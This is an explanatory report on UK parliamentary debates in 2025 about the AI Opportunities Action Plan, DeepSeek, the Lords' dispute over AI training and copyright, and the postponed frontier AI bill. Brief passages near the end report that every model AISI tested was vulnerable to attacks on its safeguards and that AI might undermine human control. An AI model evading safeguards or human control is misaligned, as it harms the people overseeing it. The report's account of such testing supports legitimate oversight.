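# AI in the UK Parliament in 2025: growth, copyright and the risks of advanced AI

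## The AI Opportunities Action Plan and the arrival of DeepSeek

In 2025 members of the UK Parliament argued about how the country could grow richer from artificial intelligence, whether AI companies may train their models on copyrighted work without permission, and whether to pass a law for the most powerful models. Most of what they said is in Hansard, the official, lightly edited record of both Houses.

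Voters elect the House of Commons, and the party that has a majority there governs. Members of the House of Lords, most of whom are appointed for life, revise bills and can send them back. Labour won a large Commons majority in July 2024 but has none in the Lords, where Conservatives, Liberal Democrats and crossbenchers (members who belong to no party) can together outvote ministers. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) records one such government defeat, by 145 votes to 126, on 28 January 2025.

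In a ministerial statement, a minister announces a policy in the chamber and then takes questions on it, often for an hour. Members also put oral questions to each department at set times and can follow up immediately. Departments answer written questions on paper, days or weeks later, so a minister can say little without having to face members in person.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. The Government tests these models through the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to a UK Parliament committee transcript. It has tested more than 30 frontier models, according to a minister's answer in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and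 Technology (DSIT), which Peter Kyle led until September 2025.

### Fifty recommendations

On 13 January 2025 the Government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Kyle had commissioned from Matt Clifford the previous July. Clifford is a technology entrepreneur who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of speculative research. The plan makes fifty recommendations. Kyle's written statement, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (UK Parliament, 2025), sets out what ministers would do first.

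The government planned to expand the AI Research Resource, a pool of public supercomputers for academics and small firms, at least twentyfold by 2030. In early 2025 it consisted of Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. The government would also create AI growth zones, where data centres would get quicker planning approval and better access to power. The first would be at Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, with a data centre that would begin at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500. An AI Energy Council, co-chaired by Kyle and the Energy Secretary, would advise on where the electricity should come from. A new team would support "sovereign" AI, meaning British companies at the frontier of AI, by helping them get computing capacity, data and talented staff.

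Kyle told the Commons that he was accepting all fifty recommendations, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) marks only 47 of them "agree". It marks two "partially agree", on creating a copyright-cleared training set of British media and on using the immigration system to attract AI graduates. Against recommendation 24, which would make the rules on text and data mining at least as competitive as the EU's, the department wrote only that it had launched a consultation. (A text and data mining exception lets software copy protected works for analysis, including AI training, without a licence.) Some of the agreements also promise less than Clifford recommended. He asked for a long-term infrastructure plan backed by a ten-year investment commitment, and the department agreed but promised only a ten-year roadmap.

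Kyle made a serious case for all this, recorded on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes Hansard. He argued that AI is arriving whatever Britain does, so the country can either shape it or wait for others to. Because AI is a general-purpose technology, it brings gains wherever people use it well. Kyle's example was hospital radiography in Huddersfield, where scans had risen from 700 a week to 1,000. He also cited the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster, for the claim that full adoption of digital technology by British businesses would add 0.5% to productivity, worth £27 billion to the public finances. But a handful of companies at the frontier will have outsized influence, and a country that hosts none of them will end up buying from countries that do. Britain has the universities and the third-largest AI market in the world. Its main shortages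 are of power, planning permission and compute, which a government can do something about.

That last step is the strongest part. The productivity figure is weaker, because it covers digital technology in general and assumes that every business takes it up. The new investment could bring useful data centres to Britain without creating the British champions Kyle wanted ("our own Googles and Microsofts"). The £14 billion of private money he announced that week came from what he called global giants. Catherine Fookes, the Labour MP for Monmouthshire, put the plans of one data centre company, Vantage, at over £12 billion, which would be most of it.

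A fortnight later, Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher and film director, challenged the growth forecast. The Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, had cited an International Monetary Fund report for gains of up to £47 billion a year. In a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Kidron debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, Kidron said he had left out the same report's suggestion that unemployment would rise by 5.5%. That criticism is fair, but her comparison of the £47 billion with the £126 billion a year that the creative industries contribute is less so, because it compares an additional gain with the entire output of a sector that would not disappear.

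### An hour in the Commons

Thirty-eight members questioned Kyle on 13 January. Alan Mak, who spoke first for the Conservatives, asked why Kyle had not stood up to the Chancellor over funding for computing. The previous summer, Labour had cancelled £1.3 billion of projects that the Conservatives had announced. Of this, £800 million was for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh (a machine that can do a billion billion calculations a second) and the rest was for the AI Research Resource. Mak pointed out that Clifford had now concluded in his report that both deserved support.

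Kyle replied that there had been nothing to cut, because the Conservatives had announced the supercomputer without ever allocating the money. He called this a fraud on the scientific community. He gave the same answer to Saqib Bhatti, another Conservative, who called the new supercomputer plans a U-turn, and to Chris Law of the Scottish National Party. Tracy Gilbert, a Labour MP from Edinburgh, accepted that the project had been unfunded but still asked for the computer.

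Both sides can be right, since a government can announce a project in good faith and leave the funding to a later budget. But Kyle's reply is awkward because his own plan was in a rather similar state. Mak asked when Kyle would publish his spending plans and did not get a date. Kyle promised a "fully costed" and "fully funded" compute strategy in the spring, while his department's response left much of the detail to that year's spending review, in which the Treasury settles what each department may spend. By the test he applied to the Conservatives, the twentyfold expansion did not quite exist yet either. Funding for exascale computing in Edinburgh did return later, and Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher and engineer, welcomed it in a speech in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Tarassenko debates involving the Northern Ireland Office*.

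Members spent a good part of the hour on bids. About a dozen, most of them Labour, put forward their own towns or regions, including Stoke-on-Trent, Milton Keynes, Peterborough, Reading, Hartlepool and Mid Cheshire. Gordon McKee recommended Scotland for its energy and cold weather. Kyle promised details of how to apply within weeks and praised nearly everyone as a champion of their area. Only Gagan Mohindra, a Conservative, argued against a site. Developers wanted to build a data centre on green belt land at Kings Langley in his constituency, and he said there was no energy for it nearby.

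Energy came up repeatedly. Catherine Atkinson of Derby North, where Rolls-Royce is developing small modular reactors, suggested placing these compact nuclear plants on or beside data centre sites, which would also reduce exposure to grid failures. Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, asked about lifelong training and people without digital access, and Andrew Pakes asked how far DSIT had got in measuring the skills shortage. The response gave that job to Skills England, a new public body, for the spring. Florence Eshalomi told Kyle that black and minority ethnic communities in particular worried about what would happen to their data. He conceded that some communities would need more reassurance than others, and said he wanted departments to publish the algorithms they use.

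Collins, Caroline Dinenage, John Whittingdale, Pete Wishart and John Cooper pressed Kyle on copyright. The boast of accepting all fifty recommendations weakened his position, because one of them was the subject of a consultation that still had six weeks to run. Dinenage said the plan made a nonsense of the consultation. Kyle said he was open-minded and would not choose between two successful industries.

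About five MPs raised safety or misuse. Lisa Smart asked whether the police could deal with deepfakes, and Mike Martin asked about algorithms that help soldiers decide whom to kill. Collins wanted guardrails, and Sureena Brackenridge thought British leadership would make AI safer for her constituents. Warinder Juss asked what Kyle would do to make AI safe "in every possible way", and Kyle cited AISI, data rights and published algorithms. Nobody asked about the frontier AI bill, the law Labour had promised in 2024 to bind the developers of the most powerful models, although DSIT said in the response it published that day that it would consult on such legislation, and gave spring 2025 as the date.

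### "A wish list rather than a plan"

Lord Markham, a Conservative and former health minister, did ask about the bill when the statement reached the Lords on 16 January. Lord Vallance, the science minister, repeated the promise of binding requirements but gave no timetable.

Markham liked the plan and doubted its speed. In the exchange, which Parallel Parliament (2025) also carries in full, he described reading that the plan would create 5,000 AI jobs, being pleased, and then finding that 4,500 of them were in construction. He noticed that new university training had a delivery date of autumn 2027, by when the field would have moved on. And he noticed that work on the new supercomputer would start with developing a "business case process". As a former minister he took this to mean a year and a half to two years in the Treasury, at the end of which the design would be out of date. (He also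 placed the cancelled supercomputer at Culham. It was meant for Edinburgh.)

Vallance answered that 2027 was one of many deadlines, most of them tight, and that Skills England would report within months. He said that Dawn and Isambard-AI would together increase Britain's AI capacity about thirtyfold once fully active in 2025. That is a real increase, but it comes from existing machines, so it does not address Markham's worry about the next machine.

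Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, saw great potential in the proposals but called them "a wish list rather than a plan at present". He asked where the public money was coming from and over what period, and whether the promised National Data Library, which is to open public datasets to researchers, would need legislation. He also asked what use sovereign compute was without sovereign cloud storage, when the police could not find a supplier able to guarantee that their records would stay in the UK. His question about funding was fair, since Vallance called the programme fully funded but said in the same sentence that it would have to go into a spending review.

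Conservative peers disagreed about whether to legislate. Lord Holmes of Richmond wanted an AI authority and much broader legislation than the Government intended. Lord Vaizey, a former minister, said legislation was the last thing anyone needed, and asked Vallance to simplify the array of public bodies left by fourteen years of initiatives. Lord Howell recalled Labour's talk of the "white heat" of technological revolution in the 1960s and said it had not ended happily. He argued that governments can help or stop growth but do not deliver it, and that the plan's 500 megawatts looked small for an industry that would need gigawatts. Vallance agreed that growth comes from the private sector and said he suspected small reactors would provide some of the power.

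Lord Wallace of Saltaire complained that public research money tends to go to the south and east of England, and that the first growth zone was at Culham in Oxfordshire. Vallance said that Culham came first because of its power supply and the prospect of quick private investment, and that zones in the north and west would follow.

### DeepSeek

Less than two weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek upset assumptions about what that computing capacity was for. Its chatbot became the most downloaded app on Apple's App Store in late January (Confino, 2025) and sent technology shares into what National News Desk's *Lawmakers push to ban DeepSeek on government devices, mirroring TikTok concerns* (2025) called a tailspin.

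The model behind it was "open-weight", so anyone with powerful enough hardware could download and run it. It also seemed to have cost very little. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new AI Chatbot DeepSeek*, Lukasz Piwek of the University of Bath put the budget at around $6 million, with some 2,000 Nvidia chips running for 55 days, where similar American models often used 16,000 or more. The United States had barred China from buying the best chips. Luo Mai of the University of Edinburgh attributed part of the efficiency to the model's "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some of its artificial neurons for any given input, so each answer takes less computation.

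Clifford's plan treats compute as the scarce resource. If a good model could now be trained this cheaply, perhaps Britain needed less compute than he thought, or perhaps a country that could never outspend America could now do more with what it had. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds expected Western developers to look for similar savings instead of relying mainly on ever more chips and data. He also warned that nobody had independently confirmed the costs. Piwek's comparison was lopsided because it set the cost of training one model against the tens of billions that American firms spend in total. Cheaper training is also a weak argument against buying chips, since a laboratory with the better method and twenty times the hardware should still beat one with only the method.

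On 28 January, in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, Lord Tarassenko compared the action plan with Stargate, an American infrastructure project backed by at least $100 billion and possibly $500 billion. He said Britain could not match such sums and should compete on its universities and health data. He did not mention DeepSeek in that speech, but in his later speech welcoming the Edinburgh money, he said it showed the power of "distillation", in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

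Members said little about DeepSeek in either chamber in those first weeks. On 4 February Baroness Blackwood, a Conservative, asked whether recent talks with China had covered the theft of intellectual property, given DeepSeek's effect on markets and the AI sector. Lord Livermore, for the Treasury, said he was not aware of any such discussions (Parallel Parliament, *UK–China Economic and Financial Strategy Dialogue*, 2025).

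Lord Alton of Liverpool, a crossbencher, tabled a written question about DeepSeek on 28 January (reprinted in Alton, 2025). He asked what assessment ministers had made of its links with the Chinese Communist Party, its built-in censorship, and its potential for military use and political interference. Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025) reports tests of the censorship by journalists at Hong Kong Free Press. When they asked the chatbot about the 2019 Hong Kong protests and the status of Taiwan, it repeated the Chinese government's position.

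Baroness Chapman replied for the Foreign Office on 10 February. She wrote in the answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that using DeepSeek was "a personal choice" and that people should read the National Cyber Security Centre's advice. She said that whatever users type goes to China and falls under Chinese law. She responded on censorship by saying that the UK supports freedom of expression and expects companies to be transparent, but she did not address the party links.

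Other governments were stricter about DeepSeek. Claims Journal's *UK Warns DeepSeek Users of Data Risks But Won’t Ban It Yet* (2025) reported that Italy's privacy regulator had blocked the app and the Pentagon had restricted it. Taiwan and Australia banned it from government devices, according to LBC's *DeepSeek usage a ‘personal choice’ for public, Government says*. Britain had already banned TikTok from government phones. So Alicia Kearns, a Conservative MP named as the questioner in UK Parliament's *Home Office* (2025), asked the Home Office on 3 February whether it had considered a ban for its officials. Diana Johnson answered that staff may process government information only with "corporately assured" AI tools, according to Parallel Parliament's *Home Office* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025) records that the Cabinet Office said much the same about government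 devices generally and, when asked in March about Australia's ban, added that security teams must approve any app before it goes on an official device.

There is some logic in this, because a rule that allows only approved tools is stricter than a list of banned ones. If officials obey it, banning DeepSeek by name adds nothing. But the same reasoning would have made the TikTok ban unnecessary, and it is unclear from these answers whether any department had approved DeepSeek. When a member asked the Ministry of Defence in March whether it had banned the app, the ministry would not comment on specific details, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2025).

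Vallance's reply on national security had the same omission. Asked what risk DeepSeek posed, he wrote that AISI tests advanced systems "wherever they come from, and whether open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, *National Security*, 2025). He did not say whether AISI had tested DeepSeek or, if it had, what it found.

### What the Government says it has delivered

Ministers kept the twentyfold target. A minister told the Lords that the compute strategy due in spring 2025 had appeared by September as a "compute road map", and that the sovereign AI team had become a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million (Westminster Brief, *Open Artificial Intelligence Service*, 2025). Leong (2025), a letter to Kidron from the Government whip Lord Leong that should evidently be dated 2026, says the unit's job is to turn British start-ups into national champions. When the Conservative spokesman asked in June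 2025 why ministers were ignoring the plan's advice and favouring dominant foreign corporations over British firms in awarding contracts, the full reply in Westminster Brief was "We are not."

Vallance had been franker in a Lords debate that spring, when he said that some parts of the plan would not work as well as expected and that others would have to move faster (Parallel Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2025).

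By its own count, the Government had met 38 of the 50 commitments by February 2026, but the commitments varied in how much they required. In about ten of its responses, DSIT had promised only to explore, scope or consider something, such as a quicker way for departments to buy AI or a headhunting team for elite researchers. It could keep such a promise by producing an options paper. The twentyfold expansion of compute is not due until 2030.

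## The Lords' fight over AI and copyright

DSIT had responded to the action plan's recommendation on text and data mining by pointing to a consultation, which ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. To train a model, developers copy billions of texts, images and recordings, many of them protected by copyright. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a junior minister at DSIT, told the Lords in June 2025, in a debate republished on Parallel Parliament, that a developer who makes such copies in Britain needs a licence from the copyright owner unless an exception applies. She said that copying done in another country is subject to that country's law.

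Ministers consulted on four options, which the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists again. They could leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, allow data mining broadly, or allow it unless the owner had opted out. They preferred the opt-out, with some rules on transparency. Existing law requires a developer to ask the owner before copying a work, but the opt-out would have let the developer copy it until the owner objected.

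The Data (Use and Access) Bill covered digital identity checks, a register of underground pipes and cables, and schemes for sharing customer data. The Conservatives had drafted most of it before they lost office. It did not address AI and copyright, but peers were debating it while the consultation was open, which gave members who wanted to change the law a bill to amend. Kidron (2024), in *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate*, asked at the bill's second reading that November why a data bill contained nothing on scraping, the automated copying of web pages. She reminded ministers that Labour, in opposition, had put its name to an amendment giving legal force to robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner lists what visiting software may copy.

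### What the amendments would have required

Kidron proposed five new clauses for the debate of 28 January 2025, with co-signatories from Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the crossbenches (UK Parliament, *Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report*). Four would have required ministers to draft regulations within six months of the Act, covering any company whose service had links with the UK. These companies would have had to comply with UK copyright law wherever they did their copying.

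They would also have had to publish the name of each crawler, a program that collects content from web pages, along with its legal owner, its purpose, the firms that receive its data and a contact for complaints. Companies would have needed separate crawlers for search and for training, so that an author could block the training crawler and still appear in search results. They would also have had to disclose the web addresses visited, the type and source of the material, how and when they got it, and enough information to identify individual works. The Information Commission, the data protection regulator, could have fined companies that refused, and copyright owners could have sued them for damages. The fifth clause only ordered a review of technical ways to prevent scraping.

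A novelist might have two chapters put online by her publisher and her whole book on a pirate site. If a chatbot answers questions about her plot suspiciously well, that proves little, because the model may have learned the plot from reviews. Her publisher's server logs may show a visit from a crawler with an unfamiliar name, but she currently cannot find out who sent it, whether they wanted training data, or whether anybody copied the pirated book. She needs to know this before she can ask for a fee or go to court.

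Under the amendments, she could look up the crawler to find the company behind it and the companies it supplied. She could ask a developer for its disclosures and check them for the pirate site's address, her title and the months in which the company collected its data. If the developer had used the book without a licence, she would have evidence for a claim. If it refused to tell her, she could sue over the refusal. Identifying one novel among billions of documents is harder, and Kidron left it to the regulations to set out how a company should do so.

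### Kidron's case and the ministers' case

Kidron told the Lords that the law was already clear and that AI companies were breaking it on a huge scale. Ministers had pointed to the number of court cases as a sign of uncertainty. She replied that someone who goes to court over stolen goods is relying on a law that is clear enough. Her amendments would therefore let 2.4 million creative workers and businesses enforce the property right they already had, without creating a new one. She thought this would take less regulation than an opt-out, under which an artist might have to chase hundreds of companies. She did not believe the consultation was open, because ministers had launched it with a preferred option. They had not properly costed that option either. When she asked officials for an impact assessment, she learned that theirs consisted of eight bullet points.

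In the same speech, she compared the creative industries' £126 billion a year with the projected £47 billion from AI. In her closing speech the £47 billion became £4.7 billion, presumably a slip. A more modest comparison would have served her better. If unlicensed training cost the sector a tenth of its output, that alone would cancel more than a quarter of the projected gain. Her other comparison was stronger. The Government pays for software licences and the NHS pays for drugs, so she asked why the creative industries should supply AI companies for nothing when those companies were resisting detailed disclosure to protect their own intellectual property.

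Ministers' first defence was that the bill would not change copyright law, which was correct. Chris Bryant, who was responsible for both data protection and the creative industries, told MPs on 3 June that "not a single word" of that law would change if the bill passed, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. A week later, in another debate on Westminster Brief, he complained, with some reason, that *The Guardian* had described it as an AI bill that would let tech companies use copyrighted material. A presenter on the *Today* programme had repeated this, and the programme had apologised.

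Ministers also wanted to consult before legislating. In January Lord Vallance asked peers to let the consultation finish. After it closed, Jones argued that good government does not assume what 11,500 detailed responses will say. Bryant wanted to legislate "in the round". He said that music and publishing would need different kinds of disclosure, that someone had to decide who owns what an AI system produces, and that a transparency rule without enforcement would not make "the blindest bit of difference".

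Kyle added, in Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), that Britain needed both sectors to prosper and that setting them against each other damaged both. He objected to the language of the debate, in which Kidron had called the Government's policy a forced marriage "on slave terms". He said that much of the copying had already happened abroad, beyond Parliament's reach, and that a law that drew AI companies to Britain would at least bring them under British rules. Both main parties had promised this bill at the election, but neither had promised to put copyright in it. Bryant thought an unelected House should therefore be cautious, especially when the governing party made up barely a fifth of its members.

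The point about foreign copying is the most serious of these. Kidron's drafting partly addressed it, because the duty to disclose depended on a company's links with the UK and not on where it did its copying, though a British regulator might still struggle to make an American company obey. The argument for waiting was good in January and weaker by June. Ministers also never agreed on how to describe the law they were defending. Kyle called it "very certain" but unfit for the digital age, Bryant said that everyone agreed it was clear, and a day later Jones called it "complex and disputed". When MPs pressed Bryant to enforce it, he answered that enforcement was up to copyright owners, who can sue. That is correct, but it supports Kidron's case for disclosure, because owners cannot sue over copying they cannot detect.

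### Five votes in the Lords

Kidron expected to lose on 28 January because both front benches had told their members not to support her, but she won by 19 votes. Although the vote was formally on a minor amendment about the regulator's reports, peers treated it as deciding the whole package, as Alliance News' *UK government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI* (2025) also reported.

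After each House has passed its own version of a bill, the bill goes back and forth between them until they agree on one text, a process members call ping-pong. Only the points they disagree on are still open. The amendment changed in almost every round.

| Lords vote | Result | What peers supported | Commons reply | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 145–126 | Regulations on crawlers and training data | Removed from the bill | |
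| 12 May | 272–125 | 49B: regulations within a year | 14 May, 297–168 | Cost to public funds |
| 19 May | 289–118 | 49D: regulations after the Government's report | 22 May, rejected | Cost to public funds |
| 2 June | 242–116 | 49F: a draft bill after the report | 3 June, 317–185 | Statement unnecessary, deadline for a draft bill inappropriate |
| 4 June | 221–116 | 49F again | 10 June, rejected | None; concessions instead |

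The Lords figure for 19 May is the official one, though press reports gave 287. The Commons totals are in Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025) and *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025).

Conservatives account for most of the increase in support for Kidron between January and May. Only 22 of them voted with her in January, but 156 did on 12 May, according to the party lists in UK Parliament's official record of the vote. They included Viscount Camrose, whose front-bench speech in January had disappointed her so much that she declined to answer it. Lord Tarassenko voted for her package in January but against her in all four later votes.

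MPs had removed Kidron's clauses and required the Government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within twelve months. On 12 May she proposed a single clause, 49B, which appears with its successors in UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Amendments*. Companies would still have to publish what they trained on, name their crawlers and give copyright owners a way to identify each work. The new clause dropped the requirement for separate crawlers and the owner's right to sue over non-disclosure. It would let ministers set lighter rules for small firms, and it relied on enforcement powers already in the bill, including fines.

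The Commons rejected 49B in one sentence, saying it "would involve charges on public funds". This invoked financial privilege, which lets the Commons reject a Lords amendment that costs public money without arguing about its merits, because the elected House controls taxation and spending. By convention, peers do not then insist on the amendment, though they may offer a different one. The reason had some basis, since a regulator has to be funded, but it also meant the Commons did not have to state an official objection to transparency.

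Kidron's next version, 49D, would have cost less and taken longer to implement. It dropped the crawler names, made enforcement optional, and gave ministers until six months after their own report to draft the regulations, which was close to the order of events ministers had asked for. Eighteen Labour peers voted for it on 19 May, the most in any of the five votes, according to UK Parliament's record of that vote. On 22 May the Deputy Speaker ruled that it still engaged financial privilege, and the Commons repeated its earlier reason word for word, as UK Parliament's *Commons Disagreement with Lords Amendment with a Reason* shows. Beyond the Vote (2025) lists 194 Labour MPs voting to reject it, with 57 Conservatives, 51 Liberal Democrats and a handful of MPs from smaller parties voting against rejection.

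Kyle complained that day that 49D included no enforcement powers. It did allow for them, but it no longer made them compulsory, as 49B had before the Commons objected to the cost.

He also made the largest concession of the dispute. He regretted that the consultation had overlapped with the bill, and that by naming a preferred option he had appeared to take sides. He had thought an opt-out might bring the two sectors together, but said, "I now accept that that is not the case." He promised expert working groups and a separate, comprehensive law, which ministers later considered including in a wider AI bill. One MP suggested that he might thank the Lords, since without them he might not have felt the need to make this statement. That is plausible, although thousands of hostile consultation responses must also have influenced him.

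On 2 June Kidron gave up on regulations altogether. Her new amendment, 49F, asked for a ministerial statement on the scale of copyright infringement and a draft bill on transparency, both within three months of the Government's report. This time the Commons argued the merits. In its official reason it called the statement unnecessary, given the documents already due, and the deadline for draft legislation inappropriate. (A summary on an MP's website, Vaz (2025), mistakenly gives public funds as the reason for this vote too.)

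Bryant's main objection was constitutional. He said no Parliament can bind its successor, and he could not think of any bill in history that had dictated the contents of a future one. Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, told him he was "dancing on the head of a pin". Her case was stronger, because a later Parliament could have repealed the duty, and the draft bill would have changed nothing until both Houses passed it. Bryant raised a stronger objection when he asked who would judge whether the draft's enforcement provisions were good enough. He also warned that a draft bill might delay a real one.

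### How close the bill came to falling

On 4 June Kidron asked peers to insist on 49F unchanged. This was riskier because a bill is lost through "double insistence" if one House insists on an amendment, the other insists on rejecting it and neither offers an alternative. The Government could not use the Parliament Acts, which eventually let the Commons override the Lords, because they apply only to bills that begin in the Commons and this one had begun in the Lords.

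Jones listed what would be lost if the bill fell, including new offences on deepfake intimate images, a way for parents to have a dead child's data preserved, and savings of 140,000 hours of NHS time a year. Lord Wallace of Tankerness, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that a vote for Kidron would only send the bill back to the Commons, which could then propose an alternative. Lord Watson of Wyre Forest, from Jones's own party, asked which minister would take responsibility if the Government let the bill collapse. Jones argued that the elected House should have the final say.

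Wallace was right that the vote would not kill the bill, though Jones's warning would have been right about another one. On 10 June the Commons insisted on rejecting 49F but offered concessions, which kept the bill alive. Ministers would publish both documents within nine months instead of twelve, and give a progress update within six. The report would also have to cover enforcement, including by a regulator, and AI systems developed abroad. Ministers had offered much the same on 4 June, but peers had preferred 49F.

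Bryant now had a new reason to hurry, because the EU was about to review whether personal data could keep flowing freely to Britain and wanted to see settled law. The Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, replied with a pastiche of *The Gruffalo* in which an AI scrapes a picture book. Dinenage said of the promised working groups that the last Government had set one up and the AI companies had walked away.

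Kidron kept her promise to accept whatever the Commons did next. On 11 June another crossbencher, the composer Lord Berkeley of Knighton, proposed adding a duty to disclose to the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. He told peers in a speech on Westminster Brief that he did not want to force a vote or collapse the bill. The Lords agreed to the Commons amendments that day, and the bill became law on 19 June.

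### What became of the opt-out

The Government issued its progress statement, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 December 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In it, ministers described their preparations for the two remaining documents. Both appeared on 18 March 2026, at the very end of the nine months.

In the report the Government dropped its preference for an opt-out. Most of the 11,520 respondents had rejected it, though many had used template letters from campaigns, so the number reflects campaign organisation as well as opinion. Some in the AI and research sectors, which the opt-out was supposed to attract, also complained that it would be stricter than the rules in other countries and would not make Britain competitive.

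Ministers did not choose a replacement. They planned to gather more evidence, watch the courts and the new transparency rules abroad, and leave licensing to the market. On Kidron's central demand, they agreed that knowing what developers train on helps copyright owners assert their rights, and proposed to work with industry on "best practice", which might inform legislation later. Their clearest proposal, on a side issue, was to end the special protection that British law has given since 1988 to computer-generated works with no human author.

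The economic assessment that Kidron had asked for in January 2025 did not settle much. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an illustration of the likely costs and benefits and identifies areas that need more evidence. Ministers conceded in the accompanying report that they did not know how much AI investment a change in copyright law would bring to Britain. That uncertainty is a fair reason not to loosen copyright, but a weaker one for delaying disclosure, which would have produced some of the missing evidence.

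The courts had not resolved the matter either. The High Court ruled in November 2025 on a case that Getty Images, a picture agency, had brought against the developer Stability AI, but Getty had dropped many of its most interesting claims at trial. The law firm DLA Piper expected any appeal to be many months away.

In March 2026 the Government did not commit to a copyright bill or set a date for one. The 1988 Act therefore still appears to govern AI training in late 2026, and the novelist still cannot look up who copied her book. Amendment 49F would have required a draft bill by 18 June 2026, a step Bryant feared would slow things down. Amendment 49D would have required ministers to produce draft regulations by 18 September.

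## The frontier AI bill that was promised and postponed

Labour promised a law for frontier AI in its 2024 manifesto and again in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the government's programme for the coming session of Parliament. Nine days later, Kyle described the law in a written statement on UK Parliament's website. It would apply only to "the small number of developers of the most powerful AI models" and would create no new rules for people who use AI. It would also give AISI a legal basis and a permanent remit. Kyle said this would end regulatory uncertainty for developers and promised to launch a consultation "shortly".

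No Act of Parliament set up AISI, so ministers can change its role, or close it, without a vote. It also has no right to see companies' models. Each company decides whether AISI gets a new model, how early and with what access. If AISI then finds that users can easily get past the model's safeguards, it tells the company, which can fix the problem or release the model anyway. According to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*, the planned bill would have required companies to submit their models to AISI for testing. Kyle did not say in his statement whether AISI could have stopped a release. If it could not, the requirement would have been much weaker, because a company could still have released a model that did badly in testing.

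### "Some form of legislation in due course"

Over the next sixteen months, members repeatedly asked when the consultation and the bill would appear.

| Date | Question | Answer on the law | Answer on the consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | None (Kyle's statement) | "highly targeted" | "shortly" |
| 16 January 2025 | Markham: what is the timeline? | "binding requirements" | |
| 10 February | Holmes: what plans are there for 2025? | "some form of legislation in due course" | "We want to consult on it" |
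| 29 April | Holmes: will there be a cross-sector law in 2025? | "committed to bringing forward AI legislation" | "later this year" |
| 2 July | Written question: on what date will the consultation start? | "looking at the case for legislation" | "later this year" |
| 21 July | Holmes: when will the consultation and bill appear? | "very wrong to try to rush this" | "preparing a consultation" |
| 17 November | Holmes: the same | "cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill" | "any consultations" |

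Lord Vallance gave all the Government's answers from January to July. In a January debate, recorded on Parallel Parliament, he said the Government would place binding requirements on developers. Less than six months later, he said in a written answer, also recorded there, that it was only looking at the case for a law. The consultation was slipping too, as it had been due in spring 2025 according to DSIT's response to the action plan.

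In the February exchange, republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), the crossbencher Lord Patel asked which areas current rules failed to cover. Vallance called control of frontier models "the unregulated area" and said existing regulators and the data bill dealt with the rest. Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, complained that Labour had promised a bill in opposition and in government while saying very little about what it would do. He asked for some reassurance "that there is actually a plan". Vallance said ministers were refining their proposals.

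Press reports soon linked the delay to the United States. City AM, citing three Labour sources, reported that a bill once expected before Christmas would be delayed until at least the summer because ministers did not want to discourage American investment. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* described fears of a backlash from the new Trump administration. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump Camp* traced the story to anonymous Labour sources who had spoken to *The Guardian*, so these reports probably count as one piece of evidence. Vallance did not give this explanation when Holmes questioned him.

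### Paris and Munich

The Government had also moved closer to Washington's position that February. At the AI Action Summit in Paris, about sixty countries signed a declaration that AI should be, among other things, open, inclusive, ethical and safe, but Britain and the United States did not. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) linked Britain's decision to the delayed bill.

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Kyle about it on 12 February. He replied by listing what Britain had signed in Paris, including statements on cyber-security and on AI and gender (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 2025). He said that national security had "prevented us from signing the overall agreement", but did not say how. Another MP asked why Britain was discussing a defence partnership with the EU while declining to sign alongside its members. Kyle answered that a couple of other countries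 had not signed either.

In April the Liberal Democrat Baroness Kramer asked Vallance which words the Government had wanted to remove, and he offered to write to her. Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, gave a fuller explanation in a July letter to Lord Effingham, who had asked her much the same thing. She wrote that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. The official objection was therefore that the text did too little. That is a good reason to ask for a better text but a less obvious reason to reject a non-binding declaration. Ministers did not tell either House what wording they had proposed instead.

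Three days after the summit, Kyle renamed AISI. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that its scientists were studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it might undermine human control. He said they were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. Every model they had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards, he said, and losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". He also assured companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access". That was true of voluntary tests, but would have been harder to say of the compulsory ones planned for his bill. AISI would share its results on foreign models with allies but could not discuss them publicly, which may be why Vallance would not say what it had found about DeepSeek.

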